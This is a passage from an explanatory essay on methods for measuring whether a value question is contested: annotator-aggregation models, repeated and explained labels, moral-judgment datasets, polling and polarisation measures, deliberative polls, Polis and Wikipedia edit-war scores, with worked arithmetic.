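3. When she answers with care, she always gives her own subgroup's correct label.
4. When she doesn't, she picks a label according to her own careless habits, for example by always choosing the first option. She may still hit the correct label by luck.

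The software's only inputs are the labels and each annotator's subgroup. It estimates the correct labels, the competences and the careless habits by finding the values that make the observed labels most probable. It can judge who was careful by checking whose answers match the correct labels, and it can work out the correct labels by giving careful annotators' answers more weight. Because each estimate depends on the other, the software starts from rough guesses and improves both until they stop changing.

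A small example shows the weighting. Ana, Ben and Carl belong to the same subgroup and judge whether an action is acceptable. Ana's competence is 0.9 and the two men's is 0.2, and all three choose evenly between the two answers when careless. Ana therefore gives the correct label with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and each of the men with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Ana answers "acceptable" and the men answer "unacceptable". The odds in favour of "acceptable" are

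(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.4 / 0.6)² ≈ 8.4,

which is a probability of about 89%. A majority vote would have gone the other way.

Ivey and colleagues tested the method on artificial data because nobody knows the true opinions behind real labels. They created 500 items with two possible labels and 150 annotators, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. Each item received five labels, so each annotator judged about 17 items on average. They varied the share of items on which the two groups truly disagreed from none to all, and the average rate of careless answers from zero to 25%.

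As the groups disagreed on more items, the older methods stayed accurate for the majority but became steadily worse for the minority. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both. Its estimates of the annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A manager using MACE on a divided pool of annotators would therefore often misjudge who was doing careful work.

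NUTMEG was weaker at estimating how many items were divisive, overestimating the number when very few were and underestimating it when nearly all were. A developer who used it to decide what to escalate would get false alarms mainly when people agree on most items. Small subgroups also need many more labels. In a second test with 10% careless answers, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a subgroup that made up 30% of annotators, but a subgroup of 10% would have needed more than 15 labels per item to match it.

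Results on real data were mixed. The researchers used ratings of politeness and offensiveness from annotators whose age, gender, race and education they knew. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels matched each group's actual spread of answers more closely on politeness. They did no better than the alternatives on offensiveness, apparently because people disagreed about it as individuals rather than by group. For instance, some annotators found an encouraging remark offensive if it contained a swear word.

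### The conscientious dissenter

NUTMEG assumes that careful people in the same subgroup never disagree. The artificial annotators followed the same rules that NUTMEG assumes, so the test shows that the inference works when this assumption is true. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption simplifies real life, and note that their term "spam" covers "any type of disagreement, adversarial or not".

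An annotator may answer every item with care and still sincerely disagree with her subgroup on one item in five. Someone who clicked evenly at random on two items in five, and otherwise followed the group, would disagree with it equally often, so NUTMEG would give both of them a competence of about 0.6. Worse, the software would discount the dissenter's answers on every other item because of those disagreements. If the developer grouped people by race, an abolitionist in a pool of white voters in 1850 would have looked like a careless worker.

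By contrast, twenty coordinated accounts that claim the same background and always give the same answers would fit the model perfectly. NUTMEG would rate them as highly competent, more so than honest people who sometimes hesitate, and would record their script as the correct view of a subgroup. Developers can group annotators by behaviour instead of background, which might preserve the abolitionist's view if there are others like her. But this would also help the coordinated accounts, because they would no longer need to claim a shared background.

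### Asking twice, and asking why

One way to tell a dissenter from a careless worker is to put the question to them again. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out why this helps. In their model, the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t depends on

- μⱼ, the answer that people in general would give;
- δᵢⱼ, this annotator's own steady departure from that answer;
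- βⱼ, how hard the item is for everyone;
- ρᵢ, the annotator's general tendencies, such as strictness or lack of expertise;
- σᵢⱼₜ, a momentary slip.

δ and σ are indistinguishable when each person labels each item only once. If each person labels the same item several times, a label that reflects a conviction tends to recur, while a mistake usually doesn't.

Researchers rarely ask annotators the same question twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 language technology papers, of which only 56 reported checking whether annotators gave the same answer again. Xu and Jurgens report that annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four tasks. This inconsistency is too large to ignore when measuring how much annotators disagree with each other.

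A consistent answer can still be a poor one. Chew and colleagues give the made-up example of an annotator without medical knowledge who twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D. To find out whether an answer is backed by reasoning, researchers have to ask for reasons, as Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained every label in one sentence. At least a month later, each annotator read all 1,933 explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense.

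The annotators still endorsed 88.6% of their own explanations when they reviewed them, and at least two of the three other annotators accepted 82.8% of them. Keeping only the labels that annotators still endorsed after reviewing their own work raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and keeping only those that the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Part of this rise is automatic, because deleting labels that others reject leaves more agreement. Some disagreement remained after both filters. The average item had 1.76 different labels at the start, 1.50 after the annotators reviewed their own work and 1.28 after the others reviewed it.

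Annotators' reviews of their own answers catch different problems from their colleagues' reviews. In one pair of sentences, the first said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as five or six cents, and the second said that inserts can cost as much as five dollars. An annotator called this a contradiction but later rejected that explanation, while two colleagues accepted it. The annotator had caught a mistake that the colleagues would have let through. But colleagues can also reject a sincere dissenter's view by two votes out of three, even after the dissenter has thought about it twice. Anyone adapting the method to value questions should therefore record the two verdicts separately, because an answer that its author upholds and everyone else rejects may be fringe dissent or an unpopular truth, but is clearly not a slip.

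Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data. On ambiguous items, the odds that an annotator disagreed with the consensus were about nine times as high as on other items, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own explanation were about a third lower. This is roughly what we would expect if disagreements on those items reflected what annotators really thought. However, the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the annotations, which may account for some of both effects. The results may also not apply to value questions such as how to allocate organs, which are much less clear-cut than the logical relations between pairs of sentences.

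### Datasets about right and wrong

The studies so far asked people to interpret a text. A few datasets come closer to value questions, but each measures something slightly different from contestedness.

Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, trained models to predict disagreement before anyone has labelled an item. Four annotators had marked which human values, such as security or achievement, lay behind arguments on controversial topics. The researchers counted an argument as subjective if at least one annotator chose differently. They scored predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged arguments that were subjective with the share of subjective arguments that the model flagged. Models that predicted disagreement directly scored up to 0.80. Models that first predicted each annotator's answer and then compared the answers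 scored between 0.25 and 0.36, below the 0.51 for random guessing.

An F1 of 0.80 does not show that an AI can recognise contested questions as they arrive, because the annotators disagreed about which values an argument draws on, and nobody asked them whether the argument was right. One person might link the case for a multi-party system to equal opportunity and another to security, although both favour such a system. Two opponents might also agree that an argument appeals to security but draw opposite conclusions from it. The best model was also most accurate on the values over which annotators disagreed least. A team could use it to decide where to collect more labels, as the researchers suggest, but a high score from it would not show that a question divides people morally.

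*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023) introduced MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios sorted by ambiguity. For the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, three annotators judged whether one action was clearly preferable, and the majority decided. The 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to tell a white lie, counted as ambiguous because the researchers had designed them that way. The three-person check is weak because if 20% of people thought a choice unclear, a majority of three annotators would still call it clear about 90% of the time.

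An AI's own uncertainty is no longer a reliable sign that a question is contested. Most of the 28 language models tested in 2023 were uncertain about the ambiguous scenarios and confident about the clear ones. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave dilemmas from the high-ambiguity set to 22 models, many of them newer. Most now leaned toward obeying the moral rule at stake, and newer releases were generally more decisive than older ones, although the dilemmas were no easier. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people and found that small additions, such as making the person in danger a relative, shifted their judgments. A scenario that leaves out such details will split people who might have agreed on a fuller version.

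In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) instead asked annotators to estimate the division themselves. The annotators wrote 292,000 everyday rules, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", and guessed what portion of people would agree with each. The options ran from under 1% to over 90%. The middle option, about 50%, was labelled "controversial", with the acceptability of abortion as its example. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) later asked language models the same question.

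Guessing can reveal disagreement that voting misses. Five annotators who all support legal abortion would vote the same way, but all five could correctly report that the public is divided. However, people's own perspectives influence their guesses. When 50 workers judged each of 400 rules, women, city dwellers and workers in Democratic-leaning states expected somewhat more agreement than others did. Forbes and colleagues also told workers to use this field to mark their own disagreement with a rule, so a low number can mean either that the worker thinks few people would agree or that she herself disagrees.

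### What five annotators can show

Suppose a team draws five careful annotators at random from the public and gives them perfect instructions. If a share q of the public dissents from the majority view, the chance that all five hold the majority view is (1 − q)⁵.

When the public divides 80 to 20 on a question, the chance that all five panelists give the majority answer is 0.8⁵ = 0.33. When only 3% of the public dissents, the chance of at least one dissenter on the panel is 1 − 0.97⁵ = 0.14, so about one panel in seven is split on a question that nearly everyone answers the same way. A single dissenter gives the panel the same entropy as a public divided 80 to 20.

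The same arithmetic affects NUTMEG's test. With a 20% minority and five labels per item, about a third of the items had no minority annotator, so the software had to infer the minority's view from how the minority labeled other items.

Careless answers can also look like disagreement. If everyone agrees on a question but annotators choose at random between two answers 10% of the time, each has a 5% chance of giving the wrong one, and 23% of five-person panels will contain an apparent dissenter. That is a larger share than if 3% of people really disagreed and every annotator answered carefully.

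Adding a few annotators does not solve this. With fourteen, the risk of missing a 20% minority is below 5%, but there is also about a 35% chance of including at least one member of a 3% minority. A team has to estimate the minority's size, which takes far more people. Among 100 annotators, a 20% minority will usually supply between 16 and 24 dissenters, and a 3% minority between one and five. Weber-Genzel and colleagues took their sentence pairs from a project that had collected 100 labels per item, so this number is feasible for a few thousand chosen questions, but it is far too expensive for every question that users put to a chatbot.

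### Who the annotators are

The calculation assumed that annotators were drawn at random from the public, but annotation teams usually choose people for expertise, cost and speed. The four annotators in the VariErr study were master's students in computational linguistics and the study's first author. All four annotators in the study of value-laden arguments came from Western backgrounds, and the researchers picked them because they had labelled the most items in common. Of the 137 workers who built Social Chemistry, 89% were white, 7% were Black and 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more. A hundred labels from a pool like that would give a precise measure of division within the pool, but not necessarily within the public.

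Labels can depend on who assigns them. Ivey and colleagues cite research in which conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Xu and Jurgens describe another study in which members of a community labelled gang-related posts differently from academics. But they warn against inferring individuals' views from their demographic group. On several tasks demographics explained little, and on offensiveness people's moral values mattered more than where they came from. Recruiting a fixed number of people from each demographic group may therefore miss relevant views. For example, a pool balanced by age, sex and race could contain almost nobody who objects to compulsory vaccination on principle.

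For some questions, the people most affected are too few to appear in an ordinary pool of annotators. Few people are waiting for a kidney, and fewer still also have a criminal record. Even a hundred annotators could agree that a criminal record should count against a patient when none of them had ever needed a transplant.

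## Divided public opinion in polls

A pollster begins where many annotation teams never do, by deciding whom the answers should represent. The pollster names a population, such as adults living in the United States, and selects people from it by a known chance procedure, which makes the likely error calculable. If a share p of n randomly chosen people give an answer, then in about 95 samples out of 100 the share in the whole population lies within

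1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p. With 2,000 respondents, the margin is 1.8 percentage points for an 80 to 20 split and 0.7 points for a 97 to 3 split. So a poll can easily tell a 20% minority from a 3% minority, which a panel of five annotators cannot.

Measuring public opinion requires proper sampling, however many people answer. In *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017) used data from iSideWith, a website that matches visitors with political candidates. Millions of people had answered its questions, but they had sought out the site, and no formula gives how much their views differ from the public's. Polls in which a pollster selects the respondents have a milder form of the same problem, because many of the people selected refuse to take part. Some respondents also have a language model fill in the survey, and others answer as a joke, which can badly distort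 a poll on something like Holocaust denial.

Polls also differ from annotation because respondents give their own opinions, and the researcher then works out how divided they are. In *Controversy in Context*, Sznajder, Gera and colleagues (2019) instead had annotators mark whether they thought other people were likely to argue about a Wikipedia topic.

### Two publics with the same average

Pollsters often offer five options, from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). Suppose two countries answer a question about compulsory vaccination as follows, in percentages:

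| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered country | 5 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Split country | 45 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 45 |

Two countries can have the same average answer of 3 even if nine people in ten hold an extreme view in one and only one in ten does in the other. Real averages also give little information about how much people disagree. In *What Societies Are Polarized About*, Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026) placed 2.13 million people from 155 countries on five scales of political attitudes. Across countries, the correlation between the average position and the amount of disagreement was between −0.23 and +0.24, depending on the scale.

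Spread is how far apart the answers are. Polarisation is the degree to which people gather in opposing camps. Intensity is how strongly they feel. Researchers don't use these words consistently, and Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, found nine different things that go by the name of polarisation. They measure spread as the distance between the two most extreme answers, and use "dispersion" for measures that take in everybody's answer, such as the standard deviation. The choice of measure can reverse the verdict:

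| Measure | Clustered country | Split country |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the extremes | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy, in bits | 1.86 | 1.47 |
| Standard deviation | 0.89 | 1.92 |
| Koudenburg's index, 0 to 100 | 15 | 94 |

Entropy ranks the clustered country as more divided. It treats the five options as unordered labels, so a public that uses all five options gets a higher score than one that mainly uses the two ends. Entropy works for yes-or-no questions but is a bad choice for graded answers.

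The standard deviation correctly ranks some pairs of distributions by how divided opinion is, but not others. *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments* (Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima, 2021) gives two distributions of answers, ordered from strongly disagree to strongly agree. The first is 40, 11, 28, 19 and 2%, and the second is 7, 38, 8, 37 and 10%. The first has a slightly larger standard deviation (1.23 against 1.19), but the second is more divided. Most of the spread in the first is between people who strongly disagree and people who are neutral, while the second has two groups of similar size on opposite sides of the midpoint.

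To build a better index, Koudenburg and colleagues had 58 researchers who study polarisation rate 15 such distributions from 0 to 100, then looked for the formula that best predicted the ratings. If n₁ to n₅ are the numbers of people choosing each option and n is the total, the index is

P = [2.14 n₂n₄ + 2.70 (n₁n₄ + n₂n₅) + 3.96 n₁n₅] / (0.0099 n²).

Each product counts pairs of people on opposite sides of the midpoint, giving more weight to pairs further apart. Pairs on the same side and pairs that include a neutral person add nothing. The two distributions above score 29 and 51. The formula's typical error against the average rating was 7.6 points, compared with 27.9 for the standard deviation, but the researchers tested it on the same 15 distributions they had fitted it to. The ratings also measure only how polarised scholars judge a bar chart to be, so they can't show that a score of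 51 predicts conflict.

Polarisation measures can differ in how much weight they give small groups. Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, define polarisation as the least effort needed to bring everybody to one position. A setting called α controls how much a group's size matters. In one example, 40% of the public is moderately against a proposal and 60% moderately in favour, and then 1% moves from the moderate supporters to the extreme. With α = 1, where each person counts equally, polarisation rises from 6.0 to 6.2. With α = 2, where large groups count for more than their share, it falls from 277 to 274. Only the direction of change can be compared between the two scales. The version that best matched the rankings of Koudenburg's experts used α = 2. So a developer who picks a polarisation measure because it matches experts' intuitions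 may also, perhaps without noticing, be picking one that discounts small minorities.

None of these measures captures how strongly people feel. Answers at the ends of an agree-disagree scale come closest, but they mix strength of feeling with the position itself. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) notes that answers can be as extreme as possible even when everyone agrees, as nearly everyone would if asked whether slavery was wrong. Pollsters have to measure how much people care with separate questions, such as how important the issue is to them or whether it would change their vote.

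### The chance that two people conflict

Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan, in *Modeling Controversy within Populations*, proposed in 2017 a measure that is easier to interpret than any of these. Contention is the chance that two people picked at random from a population hold conflicting views. If a share p answers yes and everyone else answers no, the first person says yes and the second no with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so

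contention = 2p(1 − p).

A 50/50 split gives 0.50, an 80/20 split gives 0.32 and a 97/3 split gives 0.06. Jang and colleagues rescale the result so that the maximum is always 1. For two answers this means doubling it, as *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) does when it uses the measure to audit Delphi, an AI system that gives moral judgments. The figures below are not rescaled.

Including people without an opinion lowers measured contention, because they conflict with nobody. In the 2016 American presidential election, contention between Trump and Clinton voters was about 0.44 among those who voted. It fell to about 0.15 when Dori-Hacohen and colleagues included the estimated 41% of eligible voters who stayed at home. That seems strangely low for one of the most bitter elections in recent American history.

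A low contention score can mean that most people agree or that most have no opinion, and the difference matters when an AI uses the score to decide whether to escalate a question. Suppose that 10% of people think a criminal record should count in allocating a kidney, 10% think it should not, and 80% have no view. Contention is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. If 99% of people say that slavery was wrong and 1% deny it, contention is also about 0.02. An AI that settled every low-scoring question would treat a lack of opinion as agreement. The share of people with no opinion therefore needs its own column next to the contention score.

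Measured contention also depends on which options are counted. In 2016, Utah had nearly the lowest contention of any state when the researchers counted only the two main candidates, but the highest when they included the others, because a third candidate, Evan McMullin, won 21% of the vote there. With graded answers, the basic formula has the same flaw as entropy: it treats "agree" and "strongly agree" as being in full conflict, so it scores the clustered country higher (0.67) than the split country (0.59). Dori-Hacohen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest letting pairs of answers conflict to different degrees, which is roughly what Koudenburg's index does.

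Contention also doesn't measure stakes. In 2015 millions of people disagreed about whether a dress in a photograph was blue and black or white and gold. Contention over the dress was 0.44 in an online poll, close to the 0.50 for the British referendum on leaving the European Union. Jang and colleagues therefore add a second measure, importance, which is the share of the population that the topic affects. This separates the dress from the referendum, but it would rate the kidney question as unimportant because few people ever need a transplant. It doesn't measure how much a decision matters to the people it affects.

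### Choosing the population

The same question can be contested in one population and settled in another. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, 51.9% of voters overall chose to leave, but 95.9% of voters in Gibraltar chose to remain, which gives Gibraltar a contention of 0.08. *Apolitical Intelligence?* gives the example of gun control, which divides Americans but is hardly debated in Denmark.

Dori-Hacohen and colleagues also compared the American public with American scientists, using 2014 Pew Research Center surveys. On evolution, 98% of the scientists said that living things had evolved, while 31% of the public said they had always existed in their present form. The scientists' answer should carry more weight here because the question is factual. Another question was whether to require childhood vaccination or leave the choice to parents. A requirement was favoured by 68% of the public and 86%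 of the scientists, which gives contention of about 0.44 and 0.24 respectively. This question was partly about compulsion, on which scientists have no special authority, although the researchers describe vaccines as a matter of scientific consensus.

An AI used worldwide has no obvious population in which to measure contention. Its developer could use everyone on Earth, but the combined figure can hide broad agreement within each country. If one country answers yes by 95 to 5 and another of equal size answers no by 95 to 5, contention is about 0.10 within each country and 0.50 across the two together. Whether anyone needs to escalate depends on whether the countries must share a decision. If each makes its own law, the combined figure reflects a difference between the two laws, and neither public is much divided.

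Using polls from each user's own country has the opposite weakness, because it would let an AI treat the persecution of a minority as settled wherever the majority is united in supporting it.

A sensible first step is to poll the people who have to live with the decision, including those the majority would rather not ask. For software that ranks transplant patients, this means polling the people the transplant system serves, with a separate sample of patients. For a chatbot's general advice, a developer could poll several populations and keep the results separate. Disagreement in other populations would then be a reason to re-examine a local consensus, but not enough to overturn it.

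The choice of population to poll probably matters more for some subjects than for others. Ibrahim and colleagues found that 91% of the variation in economic attitudes lay within countries and only 9% between them, so most countries contain most of the world's economic disagreements. On whether religious authority should shape law and government, 42% of the variation lay between countries. The most divisive issue also differs from country to country. Social issues such as abortion and homosexuality were the sharpest division in 31 of 47 countries in Europe and Central Asia, while economic policy was the sharpest in 16 of 27 in Latin America. Iraq is less divided than about 85% of countries on social issues but more divided than about 88% on commitment to democracy, so a poll that asked only about social issues would make it look united.

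These country profiles are less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests. When two survey programmes covered the same country, their results showed the same sharpest division in 41% of cases, compared with 33% expected by chance. The divisions that appear in a poll therefore depend largely on which questions the pollster asked. Some developers hope to use language models to simulate missing respondents, but they would still need good polls to check the simulations.

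### Opinions that depend on the asking

In 1941 Donald Rugg published the results of asking Americans about free speech in two ways. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* gives one version as "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other replaced "allow" with "forbid". Logically, anyone who would not allow the speeches would forbid them. But according to CBS News, 75% would "not allow" them and only 54% would "forbid" them. If everyone else took the other side, contention was 0.38 with "allow" and 0.50 with "forbid". Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious. If he was right, about a fifth of respondents had not settled how much those liberties mattered to them, and their answers depended on the verb.

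Some poll answers don't reflect an opinion on the question asked. For "Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs" (1980), George Bishop and three colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which was fictitious, should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion. They were not necessarily lying, since many may have guessed what the act did or expressed a general attitude to government. But their answers would have looked like real disagreement on a question that nobody could have thought about. A poll on the kidney question would probably collect many answers of this sort too, even though that question is real.

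Pollsters can reduce the problem by making it easy to say "don't know". In a 1974 experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether Soviet leaders were basically trying to get along with the United States. Interviewers offered some respondents only "agree" and "disagree", so those who didn't know had to volunteer it. Interviewers told the others that not everyone has an opinion and asked whether they had one.

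| | Agree | Disagree | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" not offered | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| "Don't know" offered | 39% | 23% | 38% |

Contention in the whole sample falls from 0.35 to 0.18 when the interviewer offers a "no opinion" option, but it hardly changes among people who gave an opinion (0.48 and 0.47). A developer who compares contention scores across polls could therefore mistake a difference in interviewing for a difference in public opinion. Discarding the extra 23% who had no opinion when offered the option would also be a mistake, because some of them may have good reason to hesitate if they are torn between two considerations they understand well.

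Polls are still useful despite these experiments, since most people's views on abortion will not change because a question uses a different verb. Pollsters can easily check how much wording matters by splitting the sample into two or three groups, asking each group the question in different words, and comparing the results. If the results differ by twenty points, the poll has not yet measured a stable division, and an AI should not treat the score as evidence for or against escalating.

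### Polling people after they have learned more

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to measure what people would think after some study, rather than what they think unprepared, as an ordinary poll does. Organisers poll a random sample, then invite some of those people to meet, usually for a weekend. Participants read briefing materials that advocates on different sides have checked, discuss the issues in small groups with a moderator, and question competing experts. At the end they answer the original questions again. In stronger designs, a control group that did not attend also answers them again.

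Some divisions shrink a great deal after people discuss them. In 2019, more than 500 American voters met for a long weekend, at an event called America in One Room, to discuss immigration, health care and three other subjects. The share of participating Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79% to 40%. Fishkin and colleagues reported that participants from the two parties moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, and came to dislike the other party less.

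Not every deliberative poll produces that result. Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean compared several in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013) and found that agreement did not generally increase. But people did agree more about how the options relate to one another. Suppose the options on vaccination are persuasion, keeping unvaccinated children out of school, and fining parents, in order of severity. After deliberation, more people ranked such options as though they lay along one line, liking each option less the further it was from their favourite. The change was larger among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively, and on less prominent issues. The larger change on less prominent issues fits the experiments on weak opinions, since people have more left to work out on a subject they have seldom considered.

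People can still disagree widely about abortion after studying it together. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, a related format with 99 members chosen to reflect the population, studied the subject over five weekends in 2016 and 2017. Afterward, 64% voted that abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons. Despite this clear majority, contention was still 0.46 among people who had heard far more evidence and argument than most voters ever will.

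Deliberative polls, which survey people after they have learned about an issue, are probably the closest that opinion research comes to measuring reasonable disagreement, though the disagreement that remains among well-informed participants is not necessarily reasonable. If opposition to compulsory vaccination fell sharply once people had questioned doctors about safety, that would be good evidence that factual error had inflated it, and the remaining opposition would be a better guide to how contested the value question is.

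But a deliberative weekend is more reliable at informing people than at making them reason in good faith. People can keep a prejudice however many briefings they receive, so a division that survives may not be reasonable. A reasonable division may also disappear, because participants can give way to confident speakers or to a wish to get along with their group. The organisers also choose which experts appear and which arguments go into the briefing, so they have already judged which positions deserve a hearing. A deliberative poll of white American voters in 1850, using materials considered balanced at the time, might have reported a thoughtful and persistent disagreement about slavery.

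### Looking for agreement across opposed groups

Deliberative polls are expensive, and the organisers write the questions. On Polis, an open-source online platform, participants write short statements themselves and vote on other people's by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* that the software is more likely to show a statement if it is new, might build consensus or would help to place the voter relative to others. The software then uses only the votes, not age, party or race, to sort participants into opinion groups, which the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes as sets of people who tend to agree with each other.

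Polis looks for statements that all the groups support. For each group g, let A be the number of members who agreed with a statement and N the number who voted on it. The software estimates the group's probability of agreeing as

P(g) = (A + 1) / (N + 2),

where the added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an estimate of exactly zero or one. Multiplying these estimates across all the groups gives the group-informed consensus.

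Suppose a statement has 95% support in two groups of 500 and 400 people, but 10% in a third group of 100. Overall, 86.5% of participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.11, or about 0.10. A statement with 75% support in every group scores 0.42. The Computational Democracy Project intends for one small group united in opposition to be able to prevent a high score. The critical study *Computing Consensus* observes that people who offer software to save democracy also promote a particular idea of what democracy is, and multiplying support across groups reflects such an idea.

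The score has two defects as a measure of contestedness. First, a low value can mean either that the groups disagree or that they all reject the statement, so finding contested statements would require calculating the same product for disagreement and looking for low scores on both. Second, each extra group lowers the product. Support of 75% in every group gives 0.56 with two groups and 0.24 with five, so scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are not comparable. The protection for small groups also depends on the software finding them. A few transplant patients scattered among thousands of participants would have no group of their own and therefore no veto.

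In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. The sample roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. Polis found two opinion groups but high consensus on most statements, and the organisers turned the results into 75 principles for training a model.

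The votes do not show that Americans mostly agree about the values an AI should follow. Under one principle, the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities". Under others, it should respect human autonomy, or freedom and equal treatment. Supporters and opponents of legal abortion can vote for all of these and expect opposite answers from the chatbot. There were also only about 34 votes per statement. With 34 randomly chosen voters and 80% support, the margin of error would be 13 points either way, before any division into groups.

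*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. A group-by-group score only partly answers this objection. The discarded statements may be more useful for escalation than the principles, because a developer looking for questions to leave to people should start with the statements that split the two groups.

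Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, sorted whole questions instead of statements. They used data from Remesh, a similar platform, where Americans had answered open questions about protest and voted on one another's answers. For each question, they picked five answers at random and counted the participants who approved of none of them. They called the question consensual if these were fewer than 5% of participants and controversial if they were more than 20%. Of six questions, four were consensual and two were controversial.

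The method suits its purpose of finding questions for which a few representative opinions are hard to choose, but it can fail completely as a measure of contestedness. Suppose a public divides evenly over abortion, half of the written answers support each side, and everyone approves of all the answers on their own side. Five random answers will usually include both sides. They all come from one side only once in 16 draws, and half the public then has no answer they approve of. On average, that leaves out 1/16 × 1/2, or about 3%, of the public, so the question would count as consensual.

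Rugg's problem also appears in the six questions. The question about what makes a protest appropriate came out as controversial, while the one about what makes a protest inappropriate came out as consensual. People may well find it easier to agree on what is wrong with a protest than on what is right with it. But if a developer had asked only one of these questions, their conclusion about whether the subject divides people would have depended on which one they asked.

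## Automatic detection of controversy

A chatbot receives too many questions for anyone to poll the public on each one. But people who argue online leave records of their disagreement, such as undone edits, reposts of their allies and angry sentences. From the late 2000s, researchers wrote software that uses these records to estimate how controversial a topic is. Some wanted to warn readers that a web page might show only one side of a dispute, and others wanted to help moderators.

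Automatic methods detect controversy from editing behaviour, networks of endorsement or text. Most are now outdated, because a developer can ask a language model whether people dispute a question. They still show what researchers have meant by "controversial" in practice, and some of the same material, such as Wikipedia's record of its own disputes, has been used in tests of language models.

### Edit wars on Wikipedia

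Wikipedia stores every version of every article, so anyone can see who reverted another editor's change by restoring an earlier version. A plain count of reverts overstates conflict because many only remove vandalism. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) adds that reverting is also a normal part of negotiating a text, and that editors can be hostile on discussion pages without reverting anything. Editors' warning tags are no more reliable. When Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues examined the English edition in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012), the heavily disputed article on euthanasia had no "controversial" tag.

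Their own score gives most weight to fights between committed editors:

1. Find every version of the article that is identical to an earlier one. Whoever restored it has reverted the editor whose change disappeared.
2. Keep only the pairs of editors who have each reverted the other.
3. Give each pair the smaller of the two editors' edit counts on that article. Vandals rarely make many edits before they get banned, so fights with them add little.
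4. Leave out the pair with the highest value, so that a feud between two people cannot make an article look controversial.
5. Add up the remaining values and multiply by E, the number of editors who took part in any mutual revert.

In symbols,

M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ),

where Nᵈ and Nʳ are the edit counts of the reverted and the reverting editor, and the sum runs over the pairs left after step 4.

Suppose Kim has made 120 edits to an article on compulsory vaccination, Lee 80, Mo 40 and a vandal 3. Kim, Lee and Mo have all reverted one another, and so have Kim and the vandal. The four pairs have values of 80, 40, 40 and 3. Dropping the 80 leaves 83, so M = 4 × 83 = 332. Without the vandal, M would be 3 × 80 = 240. The vandal adds only 3 to the sum but raises E from 3 to 4, and any extra account would also raise E by one, whoever ran it.

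Yasseri and colleagues compared the scores with human judgments and set the threshold for a controversial article at about 1,000. Of the 3.2 million articles in English Wikipedia in January 2010, about 12,000 scored above that threshold, and fewer than 100 scored above a million. The score does not depend on words, so it works in any language. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014) cites an independent study that found the score to be among the most reliable ways to identify very controversial articles.

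The score detects edit wars well, but edit wars are an unrepresentative sample of opinion. In many articles, five pairs of editors accounted for more than half of the score. Yasseri and colleagues also read the discussion pages and found that debates rarely ended on the merits. More often, someone intervened from outside, the editors exhausted each other, or one side clearly outnumbered the other. The score also almost never falls, so an article keeps its old total years after its editors have settled their dispute. To tell which disputes had ended, the researchers had to look at how fast the score was still growing.

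### Random walks through retweets

On Twitter, now called X, people usually retweet a message because they endorse it. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*, used this to measure how far the people discussing a topic had separated into two camps. Their method works like this:

1. Collect the posts that use a hashtag or closely related ones. Link two users if there are at least two retweets between them under the same hashtag.
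2. Use partitioning software to split the users into two sides, X and Y, with as few links between them as possible.
3. On each side, pick out a fixed number of users with the most links.
4. Choose a side by a coin toss, start at a random user there, and follow links at random until the walk reaches one of the prominent users on either side. Repeat this thousands of times.
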